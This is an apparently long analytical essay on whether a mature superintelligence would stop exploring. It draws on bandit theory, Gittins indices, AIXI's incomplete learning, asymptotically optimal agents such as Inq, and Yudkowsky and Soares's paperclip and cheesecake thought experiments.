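Searching for the best option can be a poor use of time. Herbert Simon, an economist and pioneer of AI, used the word *satisficing* for settling on an acceptable option instead. *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning* (Russo and Van Roy, 2018) gives an example with many levers. Each lever pays a fixed amount, which is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. If there are a million levers, an agent can't expect to find the best one without trying a large share of them. But it needs only about 100 tries, on average, to find one that pays at least 0.99, even if there are a billion levers.

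Some popular algorithms keep trying new options for too long. *Thompson sampling* draws one possible version of the world at random from the agent's current beliefs and pulls whichever lever would be best in it. When there are vastly more levers than the agent has tried, an untried lever nearly always looks best, so the agent never settles on one. Russo and Van Roy compare this with a satisficing version, which accepts the first lever above a threshold. With a discount factor of 0.9999 and unlimited levers, the maximum total discounted reward is 10,000. Thompson sampling falls short of that by 5,000, and the satisficing version by at most 100.

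The satisficing agent in this example could still be a maximiser. In the same problem, the Gittins index of an untried lever is (1 − √(1 − g))/g. When g is 0.9999, the index is about 0.99, so an agent maximising its discounted total should stop at the first lever that pays more than that. When g is 0.99, the threshold is about 0.91, and the agent can expect to find a lever that good in about 11 tries. An ideal agent can therefore stop exploring even when the supply of possible improvements is unlimited.

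Other agents satisfice because their goal is to meet a threshold. Feng and colleagues describe an operator who needs a cloud service to complete 99% of requests on time and does not need the best configuration. They count only the shortfall below the threshold. Their algorithm uses an ordinary learning method to find a promising lever, pulls it a set number of times, and then keeps using it until the evidence no longer gives enough confidence that it meets the threshold. The algorithm then searches again. As long as the best lever is better than the threshold, the expected total shortfall stays below a fixed limit, however long the agent runs. That limit rises as the threshold gets closer to the best lever's payoff, because few levers then qualify and it is harder to be sure that one does.

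This agent stops exploring but keeps learning, since it checks every payoff from the lever it uses. A mature superintelligence might similarly collect a great deal of information from its ordinary work without ever choosing an action in order to learn.

Arumugam, Gummadi and colleagues (2024), in *Satisficing Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built satisficing into agents that learn by trial and error with neural networks. They argue that an agent may be unable to find the best behaviour in an environment as large as the real world. An agent shopping online, for instance, would have to look through every seller to be sure of the best deal. A single setting controls how much performance their agents give up to have less to learn. In small grid worlds, changing it produced behaviour ranging from adequate to optimal, but the right setting varies from problem to problem and somebody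 has to choose it.

### What the rules take for granted

All these results assume that each option's payoff probabilities stay fixed. If those probabilities change over time, an old test can go out of date, and the agent has a reason to repeat it.

The basic rules also assume that the agent has a list of its options. Real research often turns up possibilities that nobody had thought of, and Weitzman lists randomly arriving opportunities among the things his model leaves out. The agent can ignore any new option whose reservation price is below the value of what it already has, so new options don't guarantee endless exploration. But an agent that has finished with every box it knows about can't conclude that nothing better exists. It needs an estimate of what it might have missed, which the basic rules don't supply.

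The rules of Gittins and Weitzman also assume that the options are independent. In practice, a test of one furnace teaches the cube machine something about every furnace that uses the same metal. Weitzman thinks it plausible that an agent should start with the options that reveal most about the others, but he doubts that any simple rule would capture this. Connections between options could make a mature agent explore more, because each test is more informative, or less, because the agent needs fewer tests. Scully and Terenin report that versions of the Gittins index still work well in some problems with connected options, although they are no longer exactly optimal.

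Finally, the agent has to survive its mistakes. In the bandit problem, a bad pull wastes one turn, and in Weitzman's basic model, Pandora never loses a prize she has already found. Weitzman notes in passing that his formula can also cover a chance that opening a box causes an accident that wipes out everything. Suppose Pandora has a prize of 100, and a free box offers a 2% chance of a larger one and a 1% chance of such an accident. She should always open the box if there is no risk of an accident, but with that risk she should open it only if the larger prize is more than about 151.

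## The argument that curiosity fades once the agent knows enough

Rules for when to stop searching were worked out for gamblers, doctors and factories, but Yudkowsky uses similar reasoning to predict how a very advanced AI would spend its time. In *In Praise of Boredom*, he imagines a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It uses some of its resources to look for better ways to make paperclips or harvest material from stars, and the rest to harvest and manufacture. It always uses the most efficient method it has found so far, and repeats it without tiring of it.

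At first the machine devotes much of its effort to the search, because anything it discovers will improve all its later work. As further thought yields smaller and smaller improvements, it thinks less and makes more paperclips.

Yudkowsky tells this story to argue that a rational agent need not get bored with exploiting, even though it has to balance exploration against exploitation. He says human boredom is only one way to explore, and not the most efficient. In *Value is Fragile*, on the site Read the Sequences, he extends the prediction to the vast majority of possible expected utility maximisers. He expects them to explore only as much as is efficient and spend most of their time on the best option they have found.

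Yudkowsky and Soares give a more extreme example in If Anyone Builds It. Their AI wants to eat tasty cheesecake, a goal they choose because nobody could calculate the best cheesecake in advance. The AI has to make candidates and try them. Given a billion galaxies, it might spend a million years and one entire galaxy on trying every plausible kind, never the same one twice, until it expects only infinitesimal gains from trying more. Then it turns all the other galaxies into the tastiest cheesecake it has found and eats that until the end of time. It knows that a human would find this boring, and it doesn't care. (Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect a real superintelligence to be obsessed with cheesecake. They expect its preferences to be wildly complex.)

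This agent would give up little by devoting a galaxy to research. Even if that galaxy produced nothing edible, its research would only need to improve the cheesecake everywhere else by about one part in a billion to make up for the loss. A second research galaxy would be worthwhile only if it added about as much again.

The paperclip maker cuts back on research gradually and may always do a little, whereas the cheesecake eater abruptly stops for good.

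### The premises

Both stories rely on the same argument, which has four premises:

| Premise | How it could fail | Later section |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent explores only to serve its goals, and discovery isn't one of them. | Training could leave it with a drive to explore. | Whether training leaves a drive to explore |
| 2. As it learns, less remains to be learned that could serve those goals. | The world could keep changing or be too large to model, or the agent could have endless thinking left to do. | Worlds that change or are too large to model; Learning by thinking |
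| 3. The expected benefit of exploring further eventually falls below the cost. | The agent could misjudge the benefit and stop too early. | Agents that stop learning too early, and the cost of never stopping |
| 4. No separate liking for novelty survives to keep it exploring anyway. | The agent could have such a liking and choose to keep it. | Whether an agent would remove its own curiosity |

If all four premises are true, the agent explores less and less until it explores little or not at all. The last premise overlaps with the first, but an agent could start out liking novelty and later stop, and the argument would still apply to the mature agent.

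Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an agent that explores only for its goals could still investigate things with no obvious use. Suppose you notice an odd patch of dirt, dig there just because you want to know what's underneath, and find buried treasure. It's hard to see what calculation would have told you to dig. They answer that a machine could look at many cases like this and learn what kinds of information turn out to be useful for reasons that weren't obvious beforehand. It could then adopt a policy of always investigating strange squawks in the bathroom, and of checking odd patches of ground when digging is easy, and refine the policy as it saw what worked.

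This is a good answer, but it also means the agent can lose interest. If the agent has dug up a million odd patches of ground and found nothing, the same policy will lead it to leave the next one alone.

Yudkowsky and Soares are more cautious about whether a liking for novelty would survive. They think a superintelligence would most likely rely on calculation, but they allow that language models might come to value some useful strategies for their own sake, as humans did. They are more confident that AIs won't have humanlike curiosity. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, from If Anyone Builds It, they add that if an AI has its own messy collection of urges, these will probably look radically different from ours. In *Won't it realize that its goals are boring?*, from the same source, they write that an AI that did get bored wouldn't be bored by the same things as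 a human.

To conclude that exploration fades, you have to rule out strange drives as well as familiar ones. An AI with a taste for unexplained radio signals would keep exploring just as surely as one with a human sense of wonder.

In *Embracing curiosity eliminates the exploration-exploitation dilemma*, Peterson and Verstynen (2021) disagree with the first premise as an account of how exploration should work. They argue that the goal of exploration should be learning for its own sake, and that a simple rule then gives optimal solutions: be curious when information is more valuable than reward, and otherwise seek reward. An agent that follows this rule could still explore less as it matures, because it might run out of things to learn, like the knowledge-seeking agent in a small world.

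### Tyler's objection

Tim Tyler, a commenter on *In Praise of Boredom*, argued that boredom is a "universal instrumental value". An agent that has most of a search space still to explore will do badly if it keeps sampling the same region, so an efficient agent tends to move on. Tyler regards this tendency as the main way boredom shows itself in behaviour. In his view, the paperclip story depends on a special case, in which the agent has exhausted its search space and so doesn't get bored.

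In Scientific American's *What Happens if an AI Gets Bored?*, the philosopher Andreas Elpidorou describes boredom as a function that alerts an agent when its situation doesn't meet its expectations for engagement and pushes it to do something else. He argues that autonomous learning agents need this function because without it they might learn the same fact over and over or sit idle with no plan for change. He worries that a confined superintelligence would need entertainment as well as containment, though he doesn't claim that future machines will necessarily be bored.

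Yudkowsky could accept much of this. He doesn't dispute that an efficient agent explores, and his paperclip maker explores a great deal at the start. But he denies that it would share the human desire for a steady trickle of new insight for its own sake, which the theory of efficient search does not require. He points out that this desire is selective even in humans. People don't want to get bored with breathing, which is too basic to vary, or with thinking, which is general enough to include endless variety. They want novelty in the activities between those extremes.

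His example also works if the AI never exhausts the search space. Suppose a cheesecake recipe involves 100 choices with ten settings each, which makes 10^100 possible recipes. A large galaxy contains only around 10^68 atoms, so the AI could never try more than a minute fraction of them. It has to generalise from the recipes it does try, and it stops when it expects too little from the next one, just as Weitzman's Pandora can stop with boxes still unopened. Yudkowsky's explanation for the paperclip maker is diminishing returns, which can set in while most of the space is unexplored.

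Boredom in Tyler's sense could even speed up the end of research. If it moves an agent away from activities that are no longer useful, it will move a mature agent away from research as readily as it once moved a young agent from one experiment to the next. Elpidorou's version has a similar limit, because a machine that makes cubes in the best possible way is not stuck in an unsatisfactory situation. Its goal includes no expectation of engagement that the situation could fail to meet.

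The word "universal" is also too strong. Bostrom's convergent instrumental values help in a wide range of situations but need not help in all of them, so exploration could qualify and still be useless to a mature agent.

Tyler raised a better objection in 2011, in a discussion of Yudkowsky's paper *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*. He argued that it makes little sense to expect an agent to explore first and exploit afterwards. Almost any ambitious agent has reason to expand through the galaxy, and learning to do that well will take a very long time because the experiments are so large. This is a problem for the cheesecake story, in which the AI finishes its research before it commits the other galaxies. It is less of a problem for the paperclip story, in which the machine thinks and harvests at the same time, but it suggests that curiosity could take far longer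 to decline than either story implies.

Another participant in that discussion suspected Tyler of confusing the experience of boredom with boredom as a pattern of behaviour. Tyler thought the distinction irrelevant. He cared whether creatures that avoid repetition only because it is useful would create a worthless future, and he saw no reason to think they would. The disagreement is partly about what makes a future good, so predicting how much a mature agent would explore can't settle it.

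Yudkowsky shows that efficient agents don't have to keep seeking novelty, and Tyler shows that they will avoid pointless repetition while they have plenty left to discover. Neither shows how long they will have plenty left. Tyler is right that this depends on the search space, and we can't find it out by reasoning about ideal agents, because it's a question about the world.

### How the argument can become circular

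If "mature" describes an agent that has already learned everything worth the effort of learning, then a mature agent stops exploring, but only because an agent with a reason to continue wouldn't count as mature. The conclusion would be true even if no agent ever reached maturity.

In their cheesecake story, Yudkowsky and Soares have the AI explore until the expected gains are infinitesimal, and they assume that a cheesecake's tastiness stays the same once the AI has learned it. Under these assumptions, the AI inevitably switches from exploration to repetition. The story correctly describes what a goal-driven agent does when the gains from exploring run out, but it gives no evidence that they will.

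In response to a worry about technological stagnation, *If Anyone Builds It* makes the empirical claim that the AI would have explored every kind of technology with the slightest chance of helping while it used up the galaxy it devoted to research. The book notes that one galaxy contains a lot of matter and energy. The claim is plausible for furnaces and ovens, but less obviously true of technologies that operate across many galaxies or whose faults take a billion years to appear.

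Tyler's position can also become circular. If "boredom" means whatever stops an agent from wasting effort on repetition, every efficient agent has it by definition. Even a machine that has made identical cubes the same way for a billion years would have it, because none of that repetition was wasteful by the machine's own standards.

To avoid the circle, "mature" has to refer only to the agent's abilities, world model and resources, and leave open whether learning still pays. The argument can then make a claim that might be false:

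*In a universe like ours, a mature superintelligence that doesn't value discovery for its own sake will reach a point, early in its existence, after which exploring is rarely worth the cost.*

The word "early" matters because the claim would be true but uninteresting if that point came only in the very distant future. "Rarely" allows for routine checks and occasional surprises. The claim would be false if useful discoveries kept arriving at a steady rate or old knowledge kept going out of date.

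An accurate world model doesn't guarantee that curiosity will fade. The cube machine might predict the output of every furnace it has built to nine decimal places and still know little about an alloy it has never made. Large resources make the argument harder to defend, because a small improvement is worth more to an agent that can use it in more places. The definition of maturity therefore combines an accurate world model, which tends to reduce the value of information, with large resources, which tend to increase it.

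### A small share of an enormous budget

A simple model shows how these two effects combine. Suppose the cube machine has R units of resources, spends x of them on research, and puts the rest into making cubes. Suppose also that after x units of research, its process falls short of the best possible one by a fraction 1/x. Its total output is proportional to

(R − x) × (1 − 1/x)

This is largest when x = √R. A machine with 100 times the resources should therefore do ten times as much research, while devoting a tenth as large a share of its budget to it.

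The result depends heavily on how quickly the returns fall. In this model the machine approaches a limit, as furnaces probably do, but cheesecake might not. Suppose each new recipe takes one unit to try, and tastiness follows a bell curve on which the average recipe is worth nothing. Improvements then get harder to find but never run out. The best of a thousand random recipes will typically be about 3.2 standard deviations above average, the best of a million about 4.9, and the best of a billion about 6.1.

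| Total resources | Research when there is a limit | Research on the bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million units | 1,000 units (one part in a thousand) | about 5% |
| 1 trillion units | 1 million units (one part in a million) | about 2% |
| 1 billion billion units | 1 billion units (one part in a billion) | a little over 1% |

In both cases, the amount of research rises as the share falls, but the shares differ hugely. An agent with a billion galaxies that faced the bell curve would want to spend millions of them on research. It could probably manage with fewer, since it would learn from its failures instead of choosing recipes at random. Still, the single galaxy in the cheesecake story depends on an assumption about how quickly returns fall, which decision theory alone doesn't supply.

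These figures are totals for the agent's whole existence. The agent does most of its research early, when a discovery can improve the most remaining work. Yudkowsky wonders in *In Praise of Boredom* whether older people tolerate repetition better because they have less time left to exploit what they find. An AI that never ages could still run short of matter. Once the cheesecake eater has turned half of its galaxies into cake, a better recipe is worth only half as much to it as it was at the start. So an agent can do no research for most of its existence, even if its total research exceeds that of all human scientists combined.

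Whether the cheesecake eater counts as curious depends on how we measure curiosity. A billionaire who gives a thousandth of her fortune to physics funds far more research than a student who reads about physics every evening, but most people would call the student more curious. In everyday use, curiosity has more to do with the share of your time and money you will give up for an answer. By that standard, the cheesecake eater is barely curious, because it devotes such a small share of its resources to finding things out.

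The amount of research a superintelligence does is a better measure of its information-seeking than the share of its resources that research takes. Whether it will still be making discoveries in a billion years depends on how much research it does then, even if that takes only a billionth of its resources. Nobody involved in the research needs to care about it. Yudkowsky suggests that his aliens, who replay one perfect video game forever, might leave the search for a better game to AIs that aren't conscious.

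Terminal curiosity, which means valuing discovery for its own sake, requires a different test. An agent that has it would sometimes give up cheesecake to learn something even when it expected a net loss. An agent that values only cheesecake would make that trade only if it expected to get at least as much value back in better cheesecakes.

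## Agents that stop learning too early, and the cost of never stopping

Even a perfectly rational agent can stop exploring because it has wrongly given up on the best option. In *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, Michael Rothschild (1974) treated a seller's possible prices as the levers of a bandit problem. He showed that a seller who experiments optimally may still never learn which price is best and may settle permanently on a worse one, an outcome economists call *incomplete learning*.

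Suppose the seller knows that price A earns an average profit of 0.5 per customer. At price B, each customer either buys, for a profit of 1, or leaves without buying. The seller thinks the share of customers who would buy at price B is equally likely to be 70% or 30%. If its discount factor is 0.9 per customer, its best plan is to charge B until refusals outnumber sales by two, and then charge A forever.

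If B is really the better price, refusals will still get two ahead at some point with probability (0.3/0.7)², or about 18%. The seller then abandons the better price permanently. It knows this may be a mistake, since it still gives B about a 16% chance of being better, but another trial would lose more on average than it would gain.

A more patient seller makes this mistake less often. With a discount factor of 0.99, it waits until refusals outnumber acceptances by four and wrongly abandons B about 3% of the time. With 0.999, it waits until the difference is seven and makes the mistake about 0.3% of the time. The risk never reaches zero if the seller discounts the future at all.

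In this example, the seller can get permanently stuck only on price A. If it kept charging B when A was better, buyers' refusals would eventually reveal the mistake. But charging A produces no evidence about B, so if the seller settles on A when B is better, nothing corrects the mistake.

### AIXI stops exploring too

The seller considers only two hypotheses, so it might seem that a more intelligent agent would avoid the problem. AIXI, a theoretical agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, considers every world that a computer program could simulate, including worlds with randomness. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, describe how it works:

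1. Before it has seen anything, AIXI gives each possible world ν a weight w(ν) of about 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces that world. Each extra bit halves the weight, so simpler worlds start out more probable. These starting weights are its *prior*.
2. After each observation, it updates the weights by the rules of probability.
3. It takes the action that begins the plan with the highest expected discounted reward, averaged over all the worlds by weight.

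No computer could run AIXI exactly, but researchers use it as an ideal. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still defines a universal Bayesian agent in essentially the same way as AIXI. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, by Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, calls AIXI a model of a maximally intelligent agent. If even AIXI can stop learning too early, greater intelligence alone won't solve the problem.

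Hutter conjectured that AIXI would, on average, eventually act as well as possible in every computable world. Orseau's *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* (2010) proved that it doesn't, and that using a different fixed prior wouldn't help. Lattimore and Hutter explain in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) that the key step was showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring. After that, some other computable world could match everything AIXI will ever see and still contain an untried course of action with much higher rewards. AIXI would behave exactly the same in that world and never find those rewards. Lattimore and Hutter found the result somewhat surprising, because people normally assume that Bayesian agents handle exploration in a principled way.

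*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives a simplified version. An agent has two buttons. The first always gives a reward of 1/2. The second gives 0 until some unknown moment, then always gives 1. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to this moment never coming, 1/4 to the second button giving 1 from the start, and the remaining 1/4 across all later moments, with later ones less likely.

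With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent should try the second button early. If it tries immediately, it can expect an average reward of at least 0.5875, compared with 0.5 if it never tries. Suppose it instead tries at step 100 and gets nothing. It now assigns a probability of 102/103 to the button never working. Any plan that includes another try is worth at most about 0.455, which is less than the 0.5 from not trying, so it never tries again. If the button starts working at step 1,000, the agent gets half the reward it could have from then on.

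Greater patience only delays this. With a discount factor of 0.999, the agent might keep trying longer, but a failure around step 1,000 or later would end its experiments in the same way.

### Never surprised and still wrong

Leike and Hutter note that AIXI learns to predict the results of its own behaviour accurately. Its predictions about what would happen if it acted differently may stay wrong, because it never collects the evidence that would correct them. An agent can therefore go indefinitely without a surprise and still be badly wrong about an action it has never taken.

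A mature superintelligence by definition has an accurate world model, but "accurate" could mean two things. If the model must correctly predict what would happen under every alternative plan, few goal-driven agents may ever mature. If the agent only has to be rarely surprised, it can mature without having found the best way to achieve its goal.

A bad prior can make the problem much worse. For any behaviour that a computer program could produce, however foolish, Leike and Hutter construct a prior under which AIXI sticks to it. Their *dogmatic prior* assigns most of the probability to a world that looks normal as long as the agent behaves in the prescribed way, but gives it zero reward forever if it ever deviates.

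Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1 and the agent gives this world a probability of about 99%. Deviating is then worth at most about 0.01, so the agent obeys as long as it expects more than that from obeying. It never gets evidence against the threat, because the normal world and the threatening world look the same to an agent that obeys. In a task that rewards correct predictions of a string of ones and zeros, such an agent could get only a third of them right for its whole existence, which is worse than tossing a coin. Leike and Hutter note that an agent that cares only about the next reward will still predict correctly, because it is too short-sighted for any threat of hell to deter it.

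Nobody would deliberately give a superintelligence this prior, and Leike and Hutter call it unnatural, but they haven't found a good way to rule such priors out. Program length depends on the programming language, so which worlds AIXI treats as simple depends on an arbitrary choice. In the language that produces the 99% threat, ordinary programs need to be only about seven bits longer than usual.

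A milder form seems realistic. Suppose the cube machine is nearly certain that a type of reactor would destroy it. It will never build one, so it will never have the experience with such a reactor that could correct the belief. But the belief may also be true, in which case testing it would destroy the machine.

### What it would take to learn enough

Lattimore and Hutter proposed two standards for whether an agent has learned its world. Let V* be the best expected reward any plan could achieve from the agent's present position, with later rewards discounted, and let V be what the agent's own plan achieves. An agent has *strong asymptotic optimality* if, in every computable world, the gap V* − V shrinks to zero over time. *Weak asymptotic optimality* requires only that the average gap over the agent's lifetime shrink to zero.

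An agent plays a slot machine with one good lever and one bad one. It pulls the bad lever only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. It meets the weak standard because these deliberate mistakes become a vanishing share of its pulls, but it doesn't meet the strong standard because its plan at each of those steps is still worse than the best one by a fixed amount.

AIXI does not meet even the weak standard. Simple remedies, such as occasionally trying a random action, also fail in general. Cohen and colleagues point out that some features of a world may appear less and less often, and an agent that explores on a simple schedule can miss them.

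An algorithm called BayesExp meets the weak standard, at least for common ways of discounting the future. It normally acts like AIXI, but it also calculates how much it could expect to learn by exploring. Learning here means a change in its beliefs about which world it is in. If w(ν) is the weight of world ν before an observation and w′(ν) is its weight afterwards, the *information gain* is

Σ w′(ν) × log(w′(ν)/w(ν))

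summed over all worlds. When the expected gain is above a threshold, BayesExp drops its normal plan and explores for a while in whatever way it expects to teach it the most. The threshold falls towards zero over time, so the agent ends up investigating even small doubts.

Lattimore and Hutter proved that no agent with a fixed, non-random rule can meet the strong standard, whatever computable discounting it uses. To find every hidden reward, such an agent would have to keep running long experiments, each of which would temporarily worsen its performance. If it ever stopped, there would be a computable world in which one more experiment would have led it to more reward.

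Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, got around this with randomness. If an agent explores at step t with probability 1/t, its chance of exploring at any given step falls to zero, but it never explores for the last time. It would explore about 14 times on average in its first million steps and about 28 times in its first trillion. Their agent, Inq, uses a more intelligent version of this idea. It considers exploratory expeditions of every length and makes each one more likely the more it expects to learn from it:

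probability of following an *m*-step expedition at a given step = the smaller of 1/(m²(m + 1)) and η × expected information gain

Here η is a constant that sets how inquisitive the agent is, and the first term keeps the probabilities from summing to more than 1. Inq meets the strong standard in every computable world, provided it doesn't become increasingly far-sighted as it ages.

### Why the information runs out

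Both agents explore less over time because they have a limited amount to learn. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) explains that the *entropy* of an agent's beliefs is the expected number of bits it needs to identify its world. An agent that could be in any of 1,024 equally likely worlds has 10 bits to learn. If it makes an expedition only when it expects to gain at least 0.01 bits, it can expect to make at most 1,000 expeditions ever.

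The entropy of a prior can be finite even if the number of possible worlds is infinite. If the worlds have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the entropy is only 2 bits. Cohen and colleagues gave Inq a prior that penalises complicated worlds slightly more than AIXI's does, so that its entropy is finite. The expected information gain then falls to zero, and Inq's probability of exploring falls with it.

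This is a much stronger version of the idea that a mature agent has little left to learn, because it covers every computable world, including those whose laws change computably over time. It still depends on the prior, and it requires an agent that can consider every hypothesis at once, which no agent smaller than its world can do.

The limit applies even to the knowledge-seeking agent, which values only learning. Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* describes an early version of this agent. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2013 interview by MIRI, which studies the risks of advanced AI, he explains that such an agent has no conflict between exploration and exploitation, because for it "exploration is exploitation". It also can't cheat the way a reward-seeking agent might by tampering with its reward signal, because planting a fact it already knows teaches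 it nothing new.

The early version, however, treated random noise as information, so it might have watched a television showing static forever. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) describes a successor that counts only information about which world it is in. The successor ignores the television once it knows that the picture is random, and it learns to predict the results even of actions it doesn't take. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) reports that both agents meet the strong standard in worlds without randomness.

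If this agent's prior has finite entropy, the amount it can still expect to learn also shrinks towards zero. But it has no other goal, so it would keep pursuing smaller and smaller discoveries for as long as any doubt remained.

### An agent that tries everything

An agent that keeps investigating every possibility will eventually investigate the dangerous ones. *On Thompson Sampling and Asymptotic Optimality* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2017) states informally that in a world with inescapable traps, an agent generally either gets caught in one or fails to be asymptotically optimal. To be asymptotically optimal, it has to explore every trap, because a trap might contain hidden treasure.

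Cohen and colleagues turned this into a theorem in their 2020 paper. It requires what they call the No Heaven assumption, that nothing the agent can do in the real world will bring it close to the maximum possible reward forever. Under this assumption, if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible to the agent. An event becomes inaccessible when, after some point, the agent never has a recognisable opportunity to bring it about with more than negligible probability.

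One such event is the agent's own destruction, so the theorem implies that the agent will either be destroyed or lose the ability to destroy itself, which Cohen and colleagues call incapacitation. A chess program that can't destroy itself hasn't lost much, but they argue that a capable agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of its power to become unable to destroy itself. People can harm themselves even with a pen, which is a known risk in mental hospitals.

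The proof works by imagining a world with a hidden reward. Suppose the agent often finds itself at the edge of a cliff.

1. Assume that it jumps only some finite number of times, say three, and never again. (It survived those jumps.)
2. Imagine a second world that is identical to the real one except that the fourth jump leads to the maximum reward forever. A computer could simulate this world if the agent gets the same results as in reality until the fourth jump.
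3. Since the agent never jumps a fourth time, it has the same experiences and behaves in the same way in both worlds.
4. In the second world, it could get the maximum reward every time it stands at the edge. By the No Heaven assumption, its actual rewards stay below that by some margin, so it falls short again and again, forever.
5. But a strongly optimal agent must eventually stop falling short in every computable world, including this one. The assumption in step 1 must therefore be false, and the agent jumps infinitely often.

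The same argument applies to any course of action a computer could specify, in any recognisable situation that keeps coming up. The proof extends the argument to courses of several steps by adding one step at a time. Cohen and colleagues call the result the Try Everything Lemma. If each jump has at least a 0.1% chance of killing the agent, the agent's chance of surviving 10,000 jumps is less than 1 in 20,000, and its chance of surviving forever if it keeps jumping is zero.

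The No Heaven assumption matters in step 4 because, without it, the agent might already be getting nearly the maximum reward. No hidden reward could then be much better, and the agent could safely stop looking. But Cohen and colleagues show that BayesExp, Inq and an agent based on Thompson sampling try everything even when a heaven exists. They also prove a slightly weaker version of the theorem for agents that meet only the weak standard.

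The theorem covers every event, not just a superintelligence's own destruction, which it might avoid by spreading copies across many galaxies. Another such event is the cube machine melting down every cube it has ever made. If the machine has strong asymptotic optimality, it will eventually do this or lose the ability to, even though its only goal is to have cubes.

This isn't a failure under the standard, which compares the agent's performance only with what is still possible from its present position. Once an agent is in a trap where all actions are equally bad, any action is optimal. Leike and colleagues add that the standard ignores any finite period at the start, so an agent could waste its first billion years and still meet it.

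### Whether Bayesian optimality is the better standard

Guaranteeing that an agent learns can therefore conflict with sensible pursuit of its goal. Suppose an agent expects a reward of 0.8 per step if it stays away from a cliff, and thinks that jumping has a 0.1% chance of leading to a reward of 1 per step forever and otherwise means death. Jumping has an expected reward of 0.001 per step, so an agent that maximises expected reward stays back and never finds out what the jump would have led to. One of the researchers who proved the theorem wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and didn't try, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question and might be missing out.

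Cohen and colleagues accept that AIXI's decision to stop exploring seems reasonable given their theorem. In a forum discussion of their paper, *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, one reader asked why they didn't simply recommend Bayesian optimality, the standard that an agent should do whatever has the highest expected value given its beliefs. The author who had posted the paper replied that this standard permits almost anything, since nearly any behavior is optimal under some prior. He agreed that a Bayesian agent balances learning and safety better, but he saw no guarantee that it would find the right balance. He preferred to have a trusted person or system explore on the agent's behalf.

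The 2020 paper includes such an agent, called Mentee, which lets a mentor choose its exploratory actions. It defers to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more from doing so. In the long run, it performs at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of deferring falls to zero. Exploring this way is safe only if the mentor is safe, and a mature superintelligence might have nobody more knowledgeable to ask.

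Another reader objected that we know the laws of physics won't change tomorrow, so we can do well without exploring so exhaustively. The author answered that we are only pretty sure of this, and that under more realistic kinds of uncertainty an agent still has to choose between giving up knowledge and risking destruction. A third reader wanted a weaker guarantee that didn't reduce to maximising expected value. The author had no really good answer beyond Mentee, and the reader's attempts kept leading back to expected value.

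Bayesian optimality seems the better guide to what a goal-driven superintelligence would do. The cube machine's goal is to have cubes, so a guarantee of eventually finding the best possible process is worthless to it if the search is likely to destroy them. It would seek such a guarantee only if its designers had built in a rule like Inq's. The author's reply is still a good reason not to assume that the machine will stop exploring at a sensible point, because whether it does depends on its initial beliefs and on which of them its experience has corrected.

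A good world model would also let the machine choose its experiments carefully. Cohen and colleagues list several existing methods of safe exploration, including one that allows only actions from which the agent can probably return to its present state. The cube machine could test an unfamiliar alloy in one furnace on a remote asteroid and lose very little if the furnace exploded. It couldn't safely run an experiment that might wipe out the galaxy. It might keep testing alloys for as long as it expected them to yield more cubes, and never run the dangerous experiment, even though the answer could be worth more than all the alloys.

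## Worlds that change or are too large to model

The cube machine will run out of alloys worth testing only if its old results stay true. If the best process keeps changing, or the world contains far more than the machine can remember, it may always have something useful to learn.

### How often to check

Suppose that in each period there is a chance h that some other process becomes better than the one the machine is using. The machine can't detect this from its furnaces, which produce as many cubes as before, but from then on it makes L fewer cubes per period than it could. It can give up k cubes to run a check that reveals the best process.

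If it checks every T periods, the checks cost k/T per period. The chance that its process is out of date t periods after a check is about ht, as long as that is small. This averages hT/2 over the interval, so being out of date costs about hLT/2 per period. In total:

cost per period ≈ k/T + hLT/2

Longer gaps make the checks cheaper and the delays more expensive. The total is smallest when the two costs are equal, which gives

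T = √(2k/(hL))

With h = 0.001, L = 1 and k = 5, the machine should check every 100 periods. It then loses about 0.1 cubes per period, half to checks and half to delay. If it never checked, it would eventually lose nearly one cube per period.

If h were 100 times smaller, the interval between checks would be only ten times as long, and it stays finite for any h above zero. Because payoffs can change, the last test of a lever goes out of date, and the machine grows less certain until another check is worthwhile. When payoffs are fixed, the last test remains just as informative, so an impatient agent can abandon a lever for good.

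Checking can still stop if the world changes too fast. A check helps only until the next change, which is 1/h periods away on average, so it can't be worth more than L/h. That limit is 1,000 cubes in this example. If h were 0.2, it would be only 5 cubes, and the machine would have no reason to check. Liu, Kuang and Van Roy (2022) found in *Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling* that Thompson sampling can do badly in changing environments because it ignores how quickly information loses its usefulness. Their algorithm gives short-lived information low priority, and it did better than Thompson sampling in every changing environment they simulated.

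The same square root appears in research on bandit problems with changing payoffs. With S changes in N rounds, an agent generally has to explore in about √(S/N) of the rounds, according to *Achieving Optimal Static and Dynamic Regret Simultaneously in Bandits with Deterministic Losses* (2026). If there is one change per 1,000 rounds, that is roughly 3% of them. An agent that explores less is slow to notice when a lever it rarely uses becomes the best. Logarithmic testing is enough for fixed payoffs but too rare for changing ones, so *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs* (2025) adds forced exploration. *Adaptive Exploration for Latent-State Bandits* (2026) includes a schedule on which the agent tests again once the chance of a change since the last test reaches a threshold. For the cube machine, checking every 100 periods corresponds to a threshold of just under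 10%.

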